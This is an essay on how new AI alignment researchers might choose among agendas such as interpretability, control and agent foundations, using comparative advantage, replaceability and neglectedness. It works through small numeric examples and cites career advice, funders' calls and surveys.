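# Comparative advantage and agenda rankings in the choice of alignment research

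## What choice does an alignment researcher face?

AI alignment research is the technical study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims that people give them and no others. Researchers divide their work among several agendas, each with its own problem, methods and account of how success would make AI safer. Newcomers have to choose among these agendas. Some join the one that experts or advisers rate highest. Others look for the one where their own skills would add most, given what everyone else is doing. The two approaches often lead to the same agenda, but they can also lead to quite different careers.

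Suppose a researcher has just finished a doctorate in mathematics and has an offer to join an interpretability project, where a team studies a language model's internal computations to explain its behaviour. The project has funding and an experienced lead, and many other researchers work on similar problems. She also has her own idea for a mathematical account of when an AI system that modifies itself would keep its original goals. Few people work on that question, and she would have to find a supervisor and a grant. She expects to be a competent interpretability researcher and possibly an unusually good theorist.

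Standard career advice gives the mathematician reasons both for and against choosing theory. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that someone with a very strong background in mathematics or theoretical computer science will probably suit theoretical alignment work. Its rough test is whether the person could have entered one of the ten best doctoral programmes in those subjects. It also warns that theory offers fewer jobs, especially for people who carry out research rather than lead it, though parts of the guide date from 2022 and 2023 and the job market may have changed. For experimental work, the guide reports that Google DeepMind's safety team would probably interview an engineering candidate who could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. The mathematician could try that in two or three months, but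 she has no comparable way to test whether her own idea is any good.

### The main families of agendas

A system is misaligned, in the usage of 80,000 Hours, when it aims to do things that people do not want it to do. The worry concerns future systems more than present ones: a sufficiently capable misaligned system might form and carry out plans that take influence over the world away from humanity. Arb Research, a group that publishes a yearly review of technical AI safety, draws the boundary more widely, around technical work intended to prevent large unintended harms from future AI systems, and leaves out policy, security and deliberate misuse. Its third review covers dozens of agendas. Most of them belong to one of six families:

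- Training-based alignment adjusts a model's behaviour by rewarding or correcting its outputs, and is the everyday work of the teams that prepare AI companies' models for release.
- Interpretability explains a model's behaviour by studying its internal computations.
- Scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors, for instance by setting two systems to argue opposite sides of a question before a judge.
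- Evaluations test whether a model has a dangerous capability or tendency, such as the ability to help build a biological weapon or a readiness to deceive its overseers.
- Control designs safeguards that would let people get useful work out of a model even if the model were trying to subvert them.
- Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on agency, goals and decision-making, meant to support the alignment of very capable systems.

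The mathematician's own idea belongs to agent foundations. The families are loosely defined. Debate between AI systems usually counts as scalable oversight, but Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists it under control evaluations. Interpretability ranges from attempts to reverse-engineer a whole model, component by component, to simple detectors that flag suspicious activity inside it.

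The families also rest on different expectations about how hard alignment will be, which matters more for her decision. Arb Research gives each agenda a "theory of change", a short account of how the work is supposed to reduce the danger. The one for training-based alignment assumes that progress will be fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive their trainers without practice. Control instead starts from the case in which the first very powerful systems are misaligned and work against the safety measures around them. Agent foundations concerns later systems that redesign themselves, and aims at a theory of what alignment would mean for them. Two well-informed people can therefore rank the same agendas differently just because they expect different things of future AI. 80,000 Hours judges that researchers disagree strongly about what will work, and that whatever a newcomer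 picks, at least some colleagues will probably think it useless.

### The terms of the choice

Personal fit is how productive a person would be in a line of work compared with others who typically do it. So the mathematician may program better than nearly everyone she studied with and still be an average interpretability researcher, because interpretability attracts good programmers. Other writers use the phrase more loosely. *Personal fit*, a topic archive from 80,000 Hours, describes it as roughly the chance of excelling in a particular job, and *AGI safety career advice*, by the researcher Richard Ngo, includes what a person enjoys as well as what they are good at.

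A person's single-player advantage is the option in which she would do the most good if everyone else's choices stayed fixed. It depends on both the importance of the work and her fit for it. The mathematician may be better suited to theory but have her single-player advantage in interpretability, if a middling contribution there does more good than an excellent one in theory.

A person's comparative advantage also depends on what other people can do. It is the option she should take in the best joint assignment of people to work, even if she would be more productive elsewhere. Suppose a second newcomer, a programmer with no gift for proofs, could do the interpretability job nearly as well as the mathematician, and both pieces of work need doing. It may then be best for the programmer to do interpretability and the mathematician to do theory, even though she would be better than the programmer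 at both. A person's comparative advantage can even be the job they are worse at, as it is for one of the two people in the example from 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?*

Comparative advantage matters when an agenda has diminishing returns, so that each additional researcher adds less than the one before, or when different kinds of work depend on each other for their value. If neither were true, a tenth interpretability researcher would add as much as the first, and everyone could work wherever they did the most good without considering what others chose.

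Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. If the mathematician declines her offer, the interpretability team will probably hire the next candidate on its list, but if she drops her theoretical idea, nobody may work on it for years. This favours theory, but less than it seems to, because if she took the interpretability job, the candidate she displaced would do other work, which might be useful.

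The last of the basic terms is neglectedness. An agenda is neglected to the extent that it receives less effort than it would in a good division of the field. A low headcount isn't enough to show this, because a speculative line of theory may only have use for five people, while an agenda with several hundred may still be short of staff. To call her idea neglected, the mathematician therefore needs some view of how the field's people and money ought to be spread, in addition to knowing that nobody else is working on it.

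### Two rules, and where the rankings come from

An alignment researcher could choose an agenda by either of two rules. She could join the one that ranks highest, or the one where her relative strengths add most, given what others are doing.

Newcomers have good reason to follow a ranking, because they know less than experienced researchers about which lines of work have already failed. Following one is also easy, because it requires no knowledge of anybody else's plans. But every reader of a ranking gets the same recommendation, regardless of what they can do or how many others have already acted on it. Choosing by comparative advantage avoids this problem but requires far more information. As 80,000 Hours concedes, people can judge personal fit by comparing themselves with others in one field, but to judge comparative advantage they would have to know how well the other members of a community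 would do in each of the jobs open to them.

Several kinds of people rank research agendas, but few of their rankings are plain numbered lists. The closest to one comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025). For *Expert Survey*, they asked specialists to rate technical research areas, partly because they were concerned that people entering the field would otherwise follow the most visible laboratories and the prevailing approaches.

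Funders rank research areas when they announce what they will pay for. When Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in early 2025, it listed 21 research areas and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. It starred its favourites, which included practical applications of interpretability. It also put a dagger beside three areas for which it set a high bar, and advised applicants with several options to avoid them. Two of these were conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and the mathematician's proposal would probably have fallen under the second. Mathematics still had a place among the starred areas, because one of them, estimating very rare misbehaviour from a model's internal structure, involves plenty of probability theory. The funder said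 that its choices leaned towards areas its own grant evaluators knew and that the list did not identify the objectively most important work, but the list will still influence applicants because $40 million is attached to it.

That call closed in April 2025, and others have followed. Schmidt Sciences, in its *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026), offered grants of up to $1 million in one tier and from $1 million to over $5 million in another, for research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced systems. Funders sometimes also seek out projects themselves. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes in *Coefficient Giving* placements where trainees work alongside the funder's grantmakers. Their tasks include assessing possible projects for importance, neglectedness and tractability (how readily extra effort would bring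 progress) and pitching neglected work to people who might take it on. A funder's preference may therefore already account for what others are neglecting, and an applicant who also adjusts for neglectedness could count the same consideration twice.

Career advisers tend to rank research agendas by choosing which ones to list. The 80,000 Hours guide lists a few "exciting approaches", among them interpretability, control and learning from human feedback at scale. Agent foundations has no entry of its own in that list, although the guide describes theoretical research elsewhere and presents the list as only a few approaches out of many. A reader in a hurry may well assume that an agenda missing from the list ranks low.

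Prominent researchers also publish their opinions, but these do not always rank agendas. In *AGI safety career advice*, Ngo recommends choosing primarily by personal fit. He means broad paths such as research, engineering, operations and politics, so his advice does not settle whether a mathematician already committed to research should prefer proofs to experiments.

### The origin of the coordination reasoning

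Comparative advantage comes from the economics of trade. The charity 80,000 Hours did much to apply it to choosing work that does good, developing the reasoning between 2016 and 2018. It was writing for the effective altruism community, whose members try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can, and its first examples were about donations and jobs at charities.

80,000 Hours' 2016 post *The value of coordination* described three ways to decide where to work. The first is to take the job with the best personal fit, ignoring what would have happened otherwise. The second is to ask how much better one would be than whoever would get the job instead, treating everyone else's plans as fixed. The third, which the post recommended, goes further and asks where one has the greatest comparative advantage within the community. The post recommended it because thousands of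 people were by then adjusting their plans to one another, and called the change a move from a single-player to a multiplayer game.

In 2018, 80,000 Hours expanded on this in *Doing good together*, which proposed that members of a community with shared aims consider its "portfolio", the way all its people and money are divided, and ask how their own choice could bring that division closer to the best one. The article credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt with the name "portfolio approach". Benjamin Todd's article on comparative advantage appeared that August. Todd presented it as research notes and said he was unsure of many of the findings, and even of how best to define the terms.

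Reasoning about charity jobs may therefore not carry over to research agendas. A charity needs one chief executive, and everyone can see when the post is filled, but nobody knows how many people agent foundations needs or whether the next person to join will find anything.

### One person's choice and everyone's

The mathematician has to decide what to do with her own career, taking the rest of the field more or less as she finds it. A sound answer to that question does not settle what happens to the field when everyone in her position follows the same rule. If a respected list names one agenda as the most promising and short of people, and three hundred newcomers read it in the same spring, each has a good reason to join. By the time they have trained, the shortage may be over, and several other agendas will have gone without recruits. If all three hundred instead looked for work that nobody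 else was doing, they might spread out so widely that no agenda had enough people to make progress.

The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Altruistic coordination* defines its subject as the study of how individuals should act when the good each one does depends on what the others choose. Much depends on responsiveness, or how far other researchers change their choices in reaction to one person's choice. If the programmer would move to theory on hearing that the mathematician had taken the interpretability job, the two can divide the work sensibly. If he would apply for interpretability posts whatever she did, she should take his plans as given. In an ordinary market, prices show what is in short supply and reward people for providing it. As 80,000 Hours points out, people trying to do good have no such prices to go by, so they have to find out in other ways what others are doing.

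## When should a researcher take an agenda they are less good at?

A researcher may do more good in her second-best agenda when one more person in her best agenda would add little and a colleague will cover the work she leaves. 80,000 Hours illustrated this reasoning with two imaginary people, Carlie and Dave, each choosing between research and outreach.

### One useful place in each role

| Person | Research | Outreach |
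|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

The figures show how much good each person would do in each role, in arbitrary units. If their contributions add up, both should choose outreach. Carlie would do 7 units of good there rather than 2 in research, and Dave would do 4 rather than 1, for a total of 11, the highest possible. Each can choose without knowing the other's choice, so comparative advantage is irrelevant.

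Now suppose that a second person in either role adds nothing. Carlie and Dave should then take different roles. If Carlie does outreach and Dave does research, they produce 7 + 1 = 8. The other way round, they produce 2 + 4 = 6. So Dave should do research, even though he is better at outreach and Carlie is better than him at research. This is because moving from outreach to research would reduce Carlie's output by 5 units, but Dave's by only 3.

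With both roles still open, Dave's single-player advantage is outreach. He also compares better with Carlie in outreach, where he is 57% as productive as she is, than in research, where he is 50% as productive. 80,000 Hours calls this a "comparative advantage situation", meaning any case in which the best joint assignment gives someone a role other than their single-player advantage.

### The same problem in alignment

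Ana and Ben are new alignment researchers choosing between interpretability and theory. Ana would produce 8 units in interpretability and 6 in theory, and Ben would produce 6 in interpretability and 2 in theory. Ana is better at both, like the mathematician in the opening example.

If their outputs add together, both should do interpretability, for a total of 8 + 6 = 14. If each agenda has useful work for only one person, Ana should do theory and Ben interpretability, because that gives 6 + 6 = 12 and the reverse gives 8 + 2 = 10. Ana loses 2 units by moving to theory, while Ben would lose 4.

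This time Ana, the stronger of the two, gives up her best option. She is only a third more productive than Ben in interpretability but three times as productive in theory. She does less good in theory but stands out more there, which is a clue that she may belong in it. Dave has no such clue, because research is his weaker role on both counts. He can only find out that he should take it by looking at what Carlie would give up.

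A strict limit of one useful place is unrealistic for research, where a second person on an agenda usually adds something. The appendix to the 80,000 Hours article replaces it with a smoother formula, which for Ana and Ben becomes:

value = √I + √T

I is the total output in interpretability and T the total output in theory. Because of the square roots, four times as much output on an agenda gives only twice the value. Ana in theory and Ben in interpretability now produce √6 + √6 = 4.90. Swapping their agendas produces √8 + √2 = 4.24, and if both do interpretability they produce √14 = 3.74. The best assignment stays the same, although a second interpretability researcher now adds some value.

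The table shows the value of every assignment under these three assumptions and two others, which give different results.

| Assignment | Outputs add | One useful place each | √I + √T | I × T | I² + T² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both in interpretability | 14 | 8 at most | 3.74 | 0 | 196 |
| Ana in theory, Ben in interpretability | 12 | 12 | 4.90 | 36 | 72 |
| Ana in interpretability, Ben in theory | 10 | 10 | 4.24 | 16 | 68 |
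| Both in theory | 8 | 6 at most | 2.83 | 0 | 64 |

### When agendas depend on each other

Two kinds of work are complementary when each makes the other more valuable. 80,000 Hours gives the example of events and marketing: people won't attend an event that hasn't been advertised, and marketing is pointless without an event. We can model this by multiplying the two outputs, as in I × T. A 50% increase in both then multiplies the value by 2.25, while doubling only one multiplies it by 2. Interpretability and theory would be complementary if, for example, theorists worked out what deception inside a model should look like and interpretability researchers then looked for it. Ana and Ben would produce 36 with Ana in theory and Ben in interpretability, 16 with the roles reversed, and nothing if they both joined the same agenda.

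Money and labour are complementary too. In another of the article's examples, a community has 30 people like Carlie and 30 like Dave. Each person can work directly on a problem or earn money to fund others who do, at $2 per worker. A Carlie can produce 3 units of direct work or earn $4, and a Dave can produce 1 unit or earn $2. If all the Daves earn, their $60 funds all the Carlies, who produce 90 units. If 20 Carlies earn instead, their $80 funds the other 10 Carlies and the 30 Daves, who produce only 60 units. So the Daves should earn, even though a Carlie can earn twice as much as a Dave.

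Complementarity also shows that the 80,000 Hours definition of comparative advantage differs from the usual one in economics. According to Econlib's *Comparative Advantage and the Benefits of Trade*, a person has a comparative advantage in producing something if they give up less of other output to produce it than anyone else would. Dave gives up a quarter of a unit of research for each unit of outreach, while Carlie gives up two sevenths, which is slightly more. By the textbook definition, then, Dave's comparative advantage is in outreach, the opposite of 80,000 Hours' conclusion.

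The two definitions disagree because the textbook compares ratios, while the example with one place in each role depends on differences. If the outputs multiply, the ratios determine the better assignment. Carlie in outreach and Dave in research then produce 7 × 1 = 7, and the reverse produces 2 × 4 = 8, so Dave should do outreach instead. The 80,000 Hours appendix still puts him in research, but only because it lowers his outreach figure from 4 to 3, which makes the reverse worth 6. Whether Dave should take the job he is worse at therefore depends on how the two kinds of work combine, as well as on how good he and Carlie are at them. Ana should do theory whether we compare ratios or differences, since she gives up 1.33 units of interpretability for each unit of theory and Ben gives up 3.

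Under increasing returns, each additional researcher on an agenda adds more than the one before. This might happen if a group must reach a certain size before it can build shared tools or check its own results. If we represent increasing returns with the formula I² + T², Ana and Ben do best by both working on interpretability, which gives 196, compared with 72 if Ana does theory and Ben does interpretability. Joining a popular agenda can be right even for someone who is better at another one. Suppose Ben could produce 7 in theory and 6 in interpretability. He should still join Ana in interpretability, because 14² is 196 and splitting up would give only 8² + 7² = 113. A researcher who avoids an agenda only because it is popular is assuming that it has passed the stage of increasing returns.

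### Three conditions

80,000 Hours concludes that people should think about comparative advantage when three conditions hold: there are diminishing returns or complementarity, other people respond to one's choices, and people's skills are poorly matched with the skills the work needs.

Responsiveness matters because a joint plan only helps if the other person follows it. In the original example, if Dave will do outreach whatever happens, Carlie would add nothing there, so she should do research and produce 2, even though the best plan had her in outreach. Similarly, if Ben will take theory regardless, Ana should do interpretability, because she adds 8 there and nothing as the second person in theory. The square-root formula gives the same answer, with a total of 4.24 if she does interpretability and 2.83 if she joins Ben.

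If Ben were set on interpretability, Ana should still go to theory, because the best plan has him in interpretability anyway. She always needs to know what Ben will do, but she needs him to be flexible only when he intends to work on a different agenda from the one the best plan gives him.

According to the article, a community's responsiveness depends on how well information about what is needed spreads, whether people act on it, and how far they agree about what is best. Agreement may be the weak point in alignment, because researchers differ so much over which agendas will work. If Ben thinks theory is a waste of time, he will not take it up just because he hears that Ana has taken the interpretability job.

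Two people who disagree about which cause matters most can sometimes help both causes by each working on the one the other prefers, according to *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (D_M_x, 2018), an EA Forum post about choosing between whole causes. In its example, Allison cares most about animal suffering but has a doctorate in machine learning, while Bettina has come to think AI matters far more but has experience in economics and farm animal activism. If Allison works on AI and Bettina works on animal suffering, both causes get a better worker. Two alignment researchers could make the same exchange if each believed in the agenda that suited the other. D_M_x admits that such direct swaps are probably impractical in most cases. A commenter on the post adds that they are hard to undo, because if Bettina gives up after three years, Allison has spent those years building skills that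 may be of little use in the cause she cares about.

The remaining condition is a mismatch between the proportion of people suited to each role and the proportion needed. Suppose a community needs equal numbers of researchers and operations staff, the people who keep an organisation running. If half its members are best suited to each role, everyone can do what suits them, but if 70% are best suited to research, some of the surplus 20% may do more good in operations. A mismatch can occur even when people have identical skills. A footnote in the article gives the example of two people who would each produce 2 in research and 7 in outreach. If each role has only one useful place, one of them should still do research, for a total of 9 instead of 7.

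### Does the argument survive in a large field?

80,000 Hours is unsure how much comparative advantage matters in large populations. One more person makes little difference to the returns on an agenda that already has hundreds, so comparative advantage may matter more in small groups and teams.

In April 2018, a few months before the article appeared, a commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* made a stronger version of this point. The commenter argued that if two people share the same values, comparative advantage should not affect their decisions. Each should do whatever has the most impact, taking into account how much one more person would add, so a shortage of operations staff matters only because it raises the impact of joining them. The commenter accepted that coordination can bring gains when there are very few jobs, but not when an organisation is choosing between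 99 and 100 operations staff, because the hundredth person still does useful work.

The objection fails when there are only two people. Suppose that each agenda has room for one useful researcher, and that Ana works in interpretability and Ben in theory, for a total of 10. They can reach 12 only by swapping. Neither can raise the total by moving alone, because whoever moved would leave one agenda empty and add nothing to the other. So two people who each ask where they would add most, given what the other is doing, can get stuck in the worse arrangement.

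In a large field they do not get stuck. Suppose that other people already produce 400 units of interpretability and 100 of theory, and that value follows the square-root formula. Ana would then add about 0.30 in theory and 0.20 in interpretability, while Ben would add about 0.10 and 0.15. Ana should choose theory and Ben interpretability, whatever the other does. If they started in the opposite agendas, each would add more by switching, even if the other stayed. So the commenter is right that they don't need to coordinate with each other. But Ana still ends up in the agenda where her output is lower, because a unit of theory is worth twice as much as a unit of interpretability. If others produced 400 units of each, both Ana and Ben should do interpretability.

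The general rule behind these figures appears in johnswentworth's online essay *Comparative Advantage is Not About Trade*, which argues that comparative advantage is a principle of optimisation and applies even where nobody trades. Its main example is a dictator who wants to build as much as possible on a group of islands but has to feed the builders. He should order the people with the largest comparative advantage in growing bananas to grow them. In the comments, johnswentworth extends the idea to any number of goods by giving each a "price", which is how much of the other goods the whole system would have to give up to get a little more of it. Each person then chooses the option that produces the most value at those prices. Theory becomes the better choice for Ana once a unit of it is worth more than 1.33 units of interpretability, and for Ben once it is worth more than 3.

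The method requires that returns not be increasing. Where they are increasing, the agenda with the best price may be the one that people have already built up, and a different agenda might do better if enough of them moved to it at once. Ana would also have to estimate the prices from what she knows of the field.

Both situations probably occur in alignment research. The hundredth person to join a popular agenda can treat its size as given. A researcher on a four-person theory agenda is in a situation more like Ana and Ben's, and may need to consider what the other three would do if she left.

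### How can anyone tell?

Even when the conditions hold, a researcher must still identify her comparative advantage, and critics doubt that many people can. Ben West's *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* (2022) describes a mistake he had seen among people considering jobs at the Centre for Effective Altruism, an organisation that supports the effective altruism community. They would say that they were the best in the world at tuning their employer's obscure database, that no charity needed this done, and that their comparative advantage was therefore to stay in their current jobs. This reasoning ignores the demand for a skill and considers only its supply. A middling graphic designer in the right organisation may do more good than the world's best specialist in something that hardly matters.

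West also points out that applicants rarely know who else is applying, and in his experience the theory misleads people more often than it helps them. He would like people to apply anyway and let the hiring manager compare the candidates. This advice works for an interpretability post, but it is little help to someone with an original theoretical idea, because no hiring manager is comparing candidates to work on it.

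80,000 Hours concedes much of this. It uses "relative fit" for how good a person would be at a role compared with the other members of their community. To judge it properly, a researcher with ten colleagues and six possible agendas would need sixty estimates of other people's abilities. The article therefore tells readers to rank their options by single-player advantage first, and to adjust the ranking only as far as their evidence about comparative advantage allows. It also offers a formula, which it calls very rough:

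long-term impact = (career capital + role impact) × (personal fit + relative fit)

Career capital here means the skills, connections and reputation that help a person later. The formula adds relative fit to personal fit, so a high relative fit can make up for a modest personal fit. Personal fit still matters, partly because people who are good at a job tend to achieve more and stay in it longer, and partly because no community is perfectly responsive.

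The easiest case to judge is one where two people who know each other are considering the same two jobs. Benjamin Todd and his colleague Matt were both deciding whether to run 80,000 Hours or to earn money to fund it and similar organisations. They concluded that Todd would run it better and Matt could earn more, so Todd became chief executive, even though earning might have been the better choice for him if he had been deciding alone. The comparison is much harder when a third person could take one of the jobs. If Ana takes an interpretability job, Ben may turn to theory, but if she takes a theory job, the interpretability job may go to somebody she has never met.

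Hiring managers can supply part of the missing information. 80,000 Hours suggests asking them how much good the other candidates would do in the role and where those candidates would go if turned down. The researcher could also ask how large an annual donation the organisation would accept in place of her work, which gives a rough measure of the work's value.

Friends are a less reliable guide. People tend to spend time with others like themselves, so a mathematician surrounded by better mathematicians may wrongly conclude that her skill is common. She may also overestimate how rare her skill is if she compares herself with the outside world and mathematics is common among alignment researchers. The article suggested in 2018 that mathematics, philosophy and software engineering were relatively common skills in the effective altruism community, although it had no survey to confirm this.

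The answer can also change after she has acted on it. Another commenter on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* imagined that C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is short of people, so C takes an operations job and D goes into research. Later E arrives, who is better at operations than C, but by then C would find it hard to move back to research. The commenter thought C should have compared himself with people likely to join later as well as those already there. Someone replied that the community still had better operations staff in the years before E arrived, so it isn't obvious that C chose badly.

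Ana would face the same risk if she moved into theory because it was short of people. Learning the subject might take her several years, and other theorists could arrive in the meantime. 80,000 Hours advises people to consider whether a shortage will last before they train for it. Her abilities may change too. Effective Altruism Concepts' *comparative advantage* warns that concentrating on current skills can encourage a "fixed mindset". A new researcher is also mostly guessing when she estimates what she would produce in an agenda she has never tried.

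## Does it matter that others would do the work, or that few are doing it?

The interpretability team would probably hire somebody else if the mathematician turned its job down, so she might conclude that taking it would achieve little. The same reasoning can make a surgeon's career look less valuable. If a surgeon who performed 100 life-saving operations had chosen another career, a different surgeon would probably have saved many of those patients.

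The surgeon example comes from the early days of 80,000 Hours, which published a correction in 2015, *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. The charity still held that people do less good in a job than they appear to, but it now stressed that nobody knows how much less. It apologised for having sometimes suggested that the good they really do is close to zero, which may have discouraged people from taking useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

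### What the runner-up does next

80,000 Hours explains the mistake with two imaginary people, Amy and Bob. Amy has been offered a place, and Bob would probably take it if she declined. The simple calculation subtracts the good Bob would have done there from the good Amy does. If the place is worth 10 units of good and there is an 80% chance that Bob would have filled it equally well, this gives Amy an impact of 10 − 8 = 2.

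This leaves out what Bob does when Amy takes the place. Suppose his next-best option is worth 6. The corrected formula adds that value, multiplied by the chance that Amy's decision is what frees him to produce it:

Amy's impact = 10 − (0.8 × 10) + (0.8 × 6) = 10 − 8 + 4.8 = 6.8

We can check the answer by adding up what both people produce. If Amy takes the place, she produces 10 and Bob produces 6, for a total of 16. If she declines, there is an 80% chance that Bob takes it and produces 10, and a 20% chance that it stays empty and he produces 6. The expected total is then 9.2, which is 6.8 less than if Amy takes the place.

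The correction can reverse a decision. If Amy could do 5 units of good in an agenda where she would displace nobody, she should go there by the simple calculation, because 5 is more than 2. By the corrected calculation, she would add 6 by taking the place, even if Bob were certain to take it otherwise, because her arrival lets the field fill one more useful role. She should therefore take the place.

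Bob's next job may have a runner-up too. Suppose Cara would certainly have taken it and done it equally well, and her next option is worth 4. Bob then adds only 4 by taking that job, so Amy's impact falls to 10 − 8 + 3.2 = 5.2. The chain ends when somebody moves into work that nobody else would have done.

The correction fails if Bob leaves the field or does work that Amy considers worthless, since the last term is then zero and her impact is 2 again. If she thought his next job harmful, say because it would speed up the development of dangerous systems, the last term would be negative. If she valued that job at −3 units, her impact would be 10 − 8 − 2.4 = −0.4, and she would do better to let him have the place. An EA Forum post, *Replaceability with differing priorities*, draws a similar conclusion for people applying to organisations where the other applicants care about different causes.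 The post rejects the idea of applying to the organisations one supports least in order to push their other applicants towards better work, partly because this would probably require misleading the employer.

Alignment researchers disagree so much about agendas that Amy has to judge Bob's next option by her own view of its value. If she has a low opinion of most other agendas, she has reason to care more about being replaceable.

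Bob may also struggle to find other work. *More sharing of top candidates*, a memo written for a 2025 meeting of effective altruism leaders, describes passing strong finalists on to other organisations as underused. If Bob has only an even chance of getting his next-best option, his expected output there is 3, and Amy's impact is 10 − 8 + 2.4 = 4.4.

### How much worse is the second candidate?

So far we have assumed that Bob is exactly as good as Amy. If employers usually see a large gap between their first and second choices, the person with the offer is much less replaceable than the arithmetic suggests.

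Competition for a job does not necessarily make the winner replaceable. *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds* (80,000 Hours, 2019) simulated hiring rounds by drawing applicants at random from two distributions of ability. When ability was normally distributed, as height roughly is, the gap between the best two applicants shrank as more people applied and settled at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability was log-normally distributed, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the gap grew as more people applied, because a larger pool was more likely to contain somebody exceptional.

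It is unclear which distribution fits alignment research. 80,000 Hours knew of some evidence that output is normally distributed even in complex jobs such as medicine, but suspected that the best academic researchers are much more productive than the rest. It warned that citation counts probably exaggerate such differences. Applicants also vary less than the whole population, because people who would be very bad at a job rarely apply and people who would be very good at it often want something more senior. Mistakes in assessing candidates further narrow the gap between the chosen candidate and the runner-up, since the chosen candidate may not be the best.

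The same model gives a different result for programmes that admit a group. With log-normal ability, the gap between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. A fellowship with ten places would therefore lose very little if its tenth choice withdrew. It would lose more if its first choice did, because the eleventh applicant would replace the best one. An applicant who expects to be near the cut-off can assume that somebody about as good would take the place, so the main consideration is what that person would otherwise do.

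There is little evidence from real employers. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 Talent Need Survey*, 25 attendees at a meeting of effective altruism leaders estimated how much money would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first. The average was $88,737 for a junior post and $455,278 for a senior one. For leaving the post empty, the averages were $272,222 and $1,450,000 respectively. By these estimates, hiring the second choice cost about a third as much as hiring nobody.

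If Bob is therefore worth two thirds as much as Amy in the place, her impact rises from 6.8 to about 9.5 (10 − 5.3 + 4.8). Under the simple calculation, which ignores Bob's next job, it rises from 2 to 4.7.

I would not rely heavily on the exact fraction. Individual answers typically differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so a few very high ones could dominate the averages. For the median respondent the gap was smaller, about a fifth of the value of a junior hire and a quarter of the value of a senior one. Respondents had only half an hour for the whole survey, and some said the questions were too hard. Their organisations also worked mainly on building the effective altruism community. Finally, managers never find out how the candidates they rejected would have performed.

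The survey also suggests that Bob might not get the job if Amy declined. The median value of a second-choice junior hire was $95,000, which Rethink Priorities thought might barely cover the cost of employing someone. If employers often prefer to leave a post empty, the chance that Bob would fill it is lower than 80%. A researcher who asks the hiring manager about the other candidates can also ask whether the post would stay empty if she declined.

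### Fixed places and open agendas

Amy and Bob are competing for a fixed number of places. An employer may have one salary to pay, or a fellowship may have ten mentors with time for one student each, so anyone who gets in keeps somebody else out. Replaceability and what the excluded person does next are then the right considerations.

An agenda as a whole is usually open to anyone who wants to work on it. If the mathematician starts on her theory of self-modifying systems, no other theorist has to stop. She affects other people through diminishing returns, since she may solve one of the easier problems and leave the next person with a harder one.

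Many careers involve both open agendas and fixed places. The mathematician's agenda is open, but she needs a grant, and if the funder has a fixed budget, her grant displaces the weakest project that would otherwise have received one. She also takes a fixed place if her supervisor has time for only one more student. She should count what the people she displaces would have done, but she need not assume that someone else would have proved each of her theorems.

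Someone else might prove her theorem later. Owen Cotton-Barratt argues that research left undone now will probably be done eventually, so the value of doing it today depends on how much further ahead it puts the field at each later date. In alignment, getting a result two years early could matter a great deal if the systems it applies to are built in those two years, but very little if they are built decades later.

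### How many people should an agenda have?

To decide whether an open agenda has too few people, we need to know how quickly its returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt proposes, as a good first approximation, that progress in a field with many different problems grows with the logarithm of the resources invested. Each doubling of effort then brings the same amount of progress, so going from 100 researchers to 200 achieves as much as going from 10 to 20. One piece of evidence is Nicholas Rescher's finding, in *Scientific Progress* (1978), that the number of first-rate discoveries rose steadily over time while the resources spent on science grew exponentially.

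For a field with several agendas, we can write:

total value = w₁ ln(n₁) + w₂ ln(n₂) + …

If n researchers on an agenda produce a total value of w ln(n), one more researcher adds approximately the derivative, w/n. The weight w measures how much good each doubling of effort on the agenda would do, and it can be high because the problem is important, tractable or both. The value of one more researcher therefore rises with the agenda's weight and falls with the number of people already working on it.

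In the best division of researchers, w/n, the value one more person adds, is the same on every agenda. If it were higher on one agenda than another, someone could do more good by moving. The ideal number of researchers on each agenda is therefore proportional to its weight. With 100 researchers and two agendas of weights 3 and 1, the ideal split is 75 and 25, where one more person adds 0.04 on either agenda.

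Suppose 90 people work on the first agenda and 10 on the second. Another researcher adds 3/90 = 0.033 on the first and 1/10 = 0.1 on the second, which is three times as much. The first agenda is still more important, but a newcomer should join it only if she would be more than three times as productive there. The last column of the table shows this break-even ratio for other ways of dividing researchers between the two agendas.

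| Researchers on each agenda (weight 3, weight 1) | Value of one more on the first | Value of one more on the second | Join the first if productivity there, relative to the second, exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 10 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 3.0 |
| 85, 15 | 0.035 | 0.067 | 1.9 |
| 80, 20 | 0.038 | 0.050 | 1.3 |
| 75, 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 1.0 |
| 60, 40 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

When the field splits 60 to 40, the larger agenda is the neglected one, because it is 15 people short of its ideal number. The table also shows how quickly the advantage of a neglected agenda can disappear. If the field splits 90 to 10 and only five people move from the first agenda to the second, the break-even ratio drops from 3 to 1.9. Moving all 15 misplaced people would do about as much good as adding almost ten researchers and keeping the 90 to 10 split.

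A researcher should not discount w/n because "someone else would have done it", since w/n already compares the field with her and without her. She should adjust it only if her choice changes where other people go. Suppose Bob was about to join the smaller agenda but goes to the larger one instead when he hears that Amy has joined the smaller. Amy's net effect is then to add one person to the larger agenda, which is worth 0.033 rather than 0.1. The corrected replaceability formula applies here too, although nobody was competing for a place.

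Diminishing returns give a community reason to spread out even if all its members agree on a ranking. 80,000 Hours recommends putting people into the best problem area until adding more would be less effective than adding them to the next best, then filling that one, and so on. Its rough guess at an ideal division puts only 40% of a community's effort in the most effective area and 15% in neglected areas that might become top priorities later. It warns that these figures could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more.

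### Is an empty agenda a good one?

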